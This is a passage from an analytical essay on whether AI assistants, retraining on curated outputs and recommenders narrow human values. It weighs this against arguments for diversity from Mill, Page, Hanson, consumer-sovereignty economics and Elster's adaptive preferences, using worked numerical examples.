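Slower change is not always worse. Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that the environment moves in a good direction, but they acknowledge that holding people to their earlier values could protect them if society were turning against human rights. The size of the lag also depends on numbers the researchers chose, and they haven't measured how strongly real assistants influence their users.

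This anchoring is a form of lock-in, but it doesn't in itself narrow values. An assistant pulls a religious user back toward her religious past and an atheist back toward his atheist past, which doesn't bring them closer together. If the environment stops changing, each assistant eventually catches up with its user and stops pulling them back.

Groups can still converge in the model for other reasons. Suppose that the best values for one group are at +1 on some scale and for another group at −1. The first group settles at

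$$\frac{w}{w + c + 2s}$$

and the second at the same distance on the other side of zero. Here $s$ is the social pull of each group on the other. The pull $c$ comes from values that the developer builds into every assistant, which this example places at zero. The table keeps $w$ at 0.05.

| Influences on the groups | Where they settle |
|---|---|
| Neither | +1 and −1 |
| Social ties ($s$ = 0.05) | +0.33 and −0.33 |
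| Developer's values ($c$ = 0.05) | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Both | +0.25 and −0.25 |

The developer's values have this effect if $a$ is 0.1 and each assistant gives them as much weight as its user's. The gap between the groups then halves even if they never meet. If the developer's values were at +1 instead of zero, the gap would still halve, but only the second group would move. Agarwal and colleagues found something similar when Indian and American writers used a model with Western habits.

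Assistants that learn from one another can also make their users' preferences more alike. With the same settings, if two assistants learn from each other half as fast as they learn from their users, the gap between the users again halves.

Whether personal assistants narrow values therefore depends on how much the assistants have in common. A chatbot today may remember things about each user, but it answers millions of people using the same underlying model. Its memory could keep users' values different by reinforcing those they already hold, while the shared model could make their values more alike.

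### Training on what people picked

People also choose between a model's outputs when they post one picture out of four or keep one draft and delete the rest. The chosen works may end up in the training data for later models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Damien Ferbach and colleagues proved that as this selection and retraining repeat, the average reward of the outputs, a measure of how strongly people prefer them, approaches the maximum, and differences in reward between outputs disappear. People's choices remove the less popular works, whereas in model collapse rare works can disappear by chance. Works that tie for the highest reward can all survive.

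Suppose a model uses styles A and B equally often, and 60 per cent of people prefer A. Each user sees two random pictures and posts the one they like better, and the next model learns only from the posted pictures. Style A's share rises to 55 per cent after one round, 89 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after twenty, although 40 per cent of people still prefer B.

Adding human work slows this down and can prevent complete uniformity. If a tenth of the training pictures in each round come from human artists who use both styles equally, style A's share settles at about 79 per cent.

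In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that human work may not provide this protection if AI has already changed the people who make it. Developers can remove AI-made works from their training data or pay people to produce new ones, but both approaches assume there are still people whose behaviour AI hasn't influenced.

Now suppose that half of the people in the example have fixed tastes, evenly split between the styles, and the other half come to prefer each style in proportion to how often the model uses it. Style A happens to start with 55 per cent of the model's output. If a quarter of the training pictures come from artists who keep using both styles equally, the model returns to an even split. If the artists instead follow the public's changing tastes, style A rises to about 79 per cent. People made a quarter of the training pictures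 in both cases, but the model influenced their choices only in the second.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that researchers haven't yet studied the complete loop, in which people whose work has become more alike supply the training data for later models. They don't think convergence is inevitable, because people may ask for different things, use models from different cultures or distrust what AI tells them. There is also little direct evidence of how often people let AI make important decisions for them.

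Shopping and streaming services have a similar problem, because their records include many choices that software made, such as songs that played automatically. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) models a recommender that learns from both the choices people make themselves and those they leave to the software. The paper proves that this recommender's recommendations become more concentrated with repeated retraining, and concludes that long-run diversity depends on the share of choices people make themselves.

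The effect in the theorem comes from the same chance losses as model collapse, and it can be very small. Suppose software makes 99 per cent of the choices in a situation, such as what to play after a certain kind of song. If each round includes 200 recorded choices from that situation, the chance that two recommendations differ settles at about 80 per cent of its original level. With 10,000 recorded choices, it stays above 99 per cent. With 200 recorded choices and software making 90 per cent of them, it settles at about 97 per cent. Popular music would lose almost nothing this way, but styles with few listeners could lose more.

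The loss is much larger if the software favours popular works. In Fleder and Hosanagar's model with two songs, the less-played song gets plays only when people choose for themselves. If 40 per cent of people would choose it but everyone leaves nine tenths of their choices to the software, it gets only 4 per cent of the plays, however many records there are. A recommender that accurately predicted each listener's tastes could avoid this by playing the song to the people who like it.

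A service could also record whether a listener searched for a song or let it play automatically, and give more weight to the searches when it retrains its software. Chaney and colleagues made a similar correction in their simulation, and choices became more varied. But the correction can't fully separate people's own tastes from the software's influence, because someone may search for a song she first heard, and learned to like, when it played automatically.

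## When a narrower range of values is a loss

People's values can become more alike because a government punishes dissent, because everyone grows up with the same stories, or because people compare two views and find one of them better. Measures of diversity don't distinguish between these causes. They also don't show whether the change was for the better. If the share of people who accept slavery falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that two random people disagree about it falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. It would fall by the same amount if the share rose to 99 per cent. To call a narrowing a loss, we need to explain what variety in values is good for.

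### Mill on different ways of living

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people should be free to live differently as long as they don't harm others. One reason was that nobody knows in advance which ways of living are good, so somebody has to try them. He called these attempts "experiments of living". He expected few to improve on existing practice, but everyone else could copy the ones that did.

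People would still need variety even if they had discovered everything there was to know, because they differ from one another, and what helps one person grow may crush another. Mill compares a way of life to a coat, which fits only if a tailor makes it to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from.

Mill's other main reason is that people develop judgement and character by making choices, and someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them, however well they did the work.

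This last reason doesn't favour every kind of variety. If an AI assistant picked a different, well-suited life for each of a million people, their lives would be diverse, but by Mill's standard the people would have had little part in them. By that standard, a million people who each thought hard and then chose the same religion would have done better.

Mill also noticed that people can be uniform and still change. Fashions in his day could change once or twice a year, provided that everyone changed together. That is narrowing without lock-in, but he thought narrowing could lead to lock-in, because people who rarely see diversity soon become unable to imagine it.

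Mill's historical evidence is poor. He credited Europe's progress to its variety and claimed that uniformity had kept China stationary for thousands of years, overlooking Chinese inventions such as printing and paper money. He also worried in 1859 that the English now "read the same things", yet between 1981 and 2022 national averages on many values moved further apart. His arguments about fit and character don't depend on this history.

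### Variety as insurance

A way of life that works badly now may work well if circumstances change. In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues call a society's ability to adapt to such changes "cultural evolvability". They illustrate this with the beaks of Darwin's finches. If every beak perfectly suits today's nuts, the birds do well until the nuts change, and then none has a better beak to pass on.

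Suppose way of life A gives people 10 units of wellbeing a year and B gives them 6. A society in which everyone follows A averages 10, while one in which a fifth follow B averages 9.2. Then the climate or the economy changes so that A gives 0 and B gives 10. If the uniform society takes 20 years to reinvent B, it averages 0 for those 20 years. The mixed society averages 2 in the first year and, if everyone then copies the minority, 10 in each of the other 19, for a total of 192. Since variety lowers average wellbeing by 0.8 a year before the change, it is worth having if such a change comes at least once every 240 years.

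These numbers are invented, and they leave out another drawback. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that people who share little find it hard to communicate and to agree on goals, so diversity can slow a society down as well as give it ideas.

The argument also applies better to some values than to others. Thrift, obedience and a taste for risk may each help in some conditions and hurt in others. It is much harder to imagine a future in which we would be glad that a tenth of the population still approved of torture. A library could preserve descriptions of old ways of life more easily than a living minority could, but descriptions are a poor substitute for people who know how to live that way and can teach others.

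### Page's theorem

Diversity can also help a group to estimate something. In *Making the Difference* (2007), Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, presents what he calls the diversity prediction theorem. If $n$ people make guesses $s_i$ about a true number $\theta$, and the average guess is $c$, then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

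The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the diversity of their guesses, measured by variance. Suppose three people guess that a queue contains 21, 24 and 30 people, and it contains 27. Their squared errors are 36, 9 and 9, which average 18. Their average guess is 25, and the individual guesses differ from it by 4, 1 and 5, so the variance is 14. The group's squared error is therefore 18 − 14 = 4, which is lower than any individual's.

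Page applies this to seven experts' predictions of the 2005 draft, in which American football teams pick new players. The experts' average error was 137.3 and their diversity was 102.9, so their combined prediction had an error of 34.4, compared with 75 for the best individual expert.

Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual accuracy. Romaniega (2023) objects that the two have unequal roles in the formula. If everyone guesses 27, there is no diversity and no error. If the first person in the queue example guesses 12 instead of 21, diversity rises from 14 to 56, but the average individual error rises from 18 to 81, so the group's error rises from 4 to 25. Adding diversity helps only if diversity rises by more than the average individual error does.

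The theorem fits values badly because it measures error against a true number. There is no known correct weight for a parent to give to obedience, so we can't calculate anyone's error as we could for guesses at the number of people in a queue. Even if there are moral truths, we have no reason to expect moral mistakes to cancel out. If half of a society accepts slavery and half rejects it, the halfway view isn't wiser than the abolitionists' view. People also don't have to live by an average, since each can follow their own values.

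Page also argues that people with different ideas can combine them into something none of them had before, and this part of his argument applies better to values. When an ice cream seller ran out of cups at the 1904 World's Fair in St Louis, for example, the waffle seller next door rolled up waffles to make cones. Mill made the same point about ways of life. But people who differ have to meet and learn from each other for this to happen, and that contact may also make them more alike.

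### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the loss of variety is already doing serious damage. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures improve much as species do, through variation and selection. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine or disease could destroy one that adopted harmful norms, and its neighbours took its place. Hanson says these cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die, while activists keep changing cultural norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

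Hanson's argument is about norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as expectations about marriage and children. He accepts that technology and business practices, which individuals can vary freely, are still improving fast.

Suppose that each culture has a 10 per cent chance per century of adopting a ruinous norm. Among 1,000 cultures, about 100 will adopt one in any century, and the other 900 can replace them. A single world culture has the same 10 per cent chance, but if it adopts a ruinous norm, there is no other culture to replace it or copy from. Over ten centuries, the chance that it does so at least once is about 65 per cent.

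Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. If current trends continued, he writes, the world's population and economy would shrink, innovation would stop, and fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish would eventually dominate. He finds no attractive remedy. Splitting the world into isolated cultures would slow innovation, and bringing back war and disease would be terrible.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online post, asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. It argues that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. Hanson replied that people value parts of their own culture that would disappear with it, and that the fall of a global culture would probably cause widespread destruction.

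The reply is reasonable, but it means that Hanson doesn't judge cultures by whether they survive. A culture can survive for centuries while treating many of its members cruelly. His factual claim about a single world culture is also doubtful for ordinary people, whose values have often moved apart between countries. It may be truer of the elites he has in mind.

### The right to choose the same thing

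Consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers' choices should decide what producers make. Someone who accepts it will see no reason to interfere if people freely choose similar books and come to hold similar values. The economist William Harold Hutt popularized the term in a 1936 book. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, traces the idea to Mill's belief that individuals should rule their own lives. Mill also made the best-known argument against uniformity, so an argument for leaving uniform choices alone comes partly from the same source.

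Hutt cared mainly about power. Persky (1993) writes in *Retrospectives* that Hutt paid only passing attention to whether free choice made consumers as well off as possible. Later economists relied more on the idea that it does. Standard welfare economics infers people's interests from their choices and assumes that the preferences behind those choices are consistent and stable (Thoma, 2020).

If exposure to AI-made culture changes what people want, their choices become a less reliable guide to what is good for them. That doesn't mean somebody else should choose for them. A government that banned AI novels to protect readers' future tastes would be acting on its own view of which tastes people should have.

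Agreement can also be a sign of progress. In *On Liberty*, Mill accepted uniformity of opinion if it came from the fullest and freest comparison of opposing views, and he expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved. But he thought people who never have to defend a truth may forget the reasons for it, so he wanted teachers to find some substitute for real opponents. On this view, students should understand the arguments that people once made for slavery, even though we don't need anyone to believe them.

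### When people learn to like what they can get

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, the social theorist Jon Elster asks why a fair society should go by people's wants if those wants have adjusted to what is available. The fox is no less satisfied when it is kept away from the grapes, but only because it has stopped wanting them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences.

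The same process can hide a loss from economists. Suppose a listener can choose folk or pop, and we calculate her consumer surplus with the formula Reimers and Waldfogel used for books. At first she rates folk at 2 and pop at 1. Then folk disappears, and some years later she rates pop at 2.4 and folk at 0.

| Situation | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Old tastes, both available | 2.41 |
| Old tastes, only pop available | 1.31 |
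| New tastes, only pop available | 2.49 |
| New tastes, both available | 2.57 |

When folk disappears, she loses nearly half of her surplus. An economist who estimates her tastes years later from what she plays will find a surplus slightly higher than the original. Bringing folk back would now appear to add only 0.08 to her surplus, although losing it reduced her surplus by 1.10. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of the surplus from AI books has the same limit, because it can't show whether those books have changed readers' tastes.

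A preface to Elster's book *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which people's preferences could adapt to anything. Every policy would then satisfy them, so we couldn't use satisfaction to choose between policies.

But the listener may have discovered that pop is better than she thought. Elster suggests checking whether the change reverses when people return to their old situation. If a farm worker moves to a city and comes to prefer it because he has learned something about cities, moving back to the farm won't by itself restore his old preference. If he comes to prefer whichever place he lives in, he has only got used to each. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since an addiction can also be hard to reverse. The test may also take a long time. People who moved between American states kept part of their old taste in brands for decades, so a listener who still preferred pop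 after a year of folk might just be slow to change.

He offers another check, which doesn't require waiting. A fox that gives up grapes has no reason to change its mind about raspberries and strawberries. If someone reverses her ranking of the options she has lost, the cause is probably something other than sensible adjustment.

AI-made culture differs from the fable because old songs and books usually remain available. A listener who has drifted away from folk on a streaming service can still play it. Her case is closer to the fox's if she can no longer find new folk songs or if musicians have stopped making them.

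Elster's argument can also support a change in tastes. He considers people who were content before the Industrial Revolution and then came to want more than the new economy could give them. Each society was better by the tastes people had while living in it, so someone who can only compare rankings can't decide between them. Someone who can add up satisfaction might have to choose the old society, because people there were more content. Elster rejects that conclusion because he thinks a gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction. If AI tools led people to want kinds of music that no record company had offered them, they could be less satisfied than before and still be better off.

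Philosophers disagree about how much adaptation matters. Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that focusing on it is a mistake. Adaptation alone doesn't make a preference bad. Most people love the food they grew up with because it was what they had, and there is nothing wrong with that.

### Judging a change of values

We have to use some values to judge a change in values, and the change will often look like a loss by the old values and a gain by the new ones. Each of the eight definitions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compared has trouble with this, and preferences alone can't settle which values to use.

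Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences leave out people's reasons. They add that the usual theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but provides no way to judge which are acceptable, so it counts a consistent bigot as rational. The theory also assumes that people can always rank their options. In their example, someone chooses between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. If she is forced to pick one for a model's training data, the data will contain a ranking that she doesn't have.

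Recording people's reasons would make some changes in their values easier to judge. Suppose support for assisted dying rises in two countries. In one, people have heard from doctors, patients and religious opponents, and can explain what changed their minds. In the other, they have mostly heard one chatbot's summary of what everyone thinks, as in the lock-in models. Support might be identical in both, but only the first country's agreement comes from the kind of comparison Mill wanted. Elster would also give more weight to people who have experienced both sides of a question, such as those who have lived in both a strict religious community and a secular city.

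The process by which values change can't alone settle whether the change is good. Slavery ended largely through war and law, and many slaveholders never changed their minds through free discussion. The change was still progress because of the harm slavery did to enslaved people, and that moral argument would hold even if opinion had changed for bad reasons.

Many disagreements about values aren't like this. A family that prizes obedience and one that prizes independence may both raise happy children, and which approach works better may depend on the child. If AI-written stories and advice led nearly all parents to choose independence, the parents might be satisfied, but children who would have done better in a stricter home would be worse off, and surveys of their parents' preferences wouldn't detect the loss.
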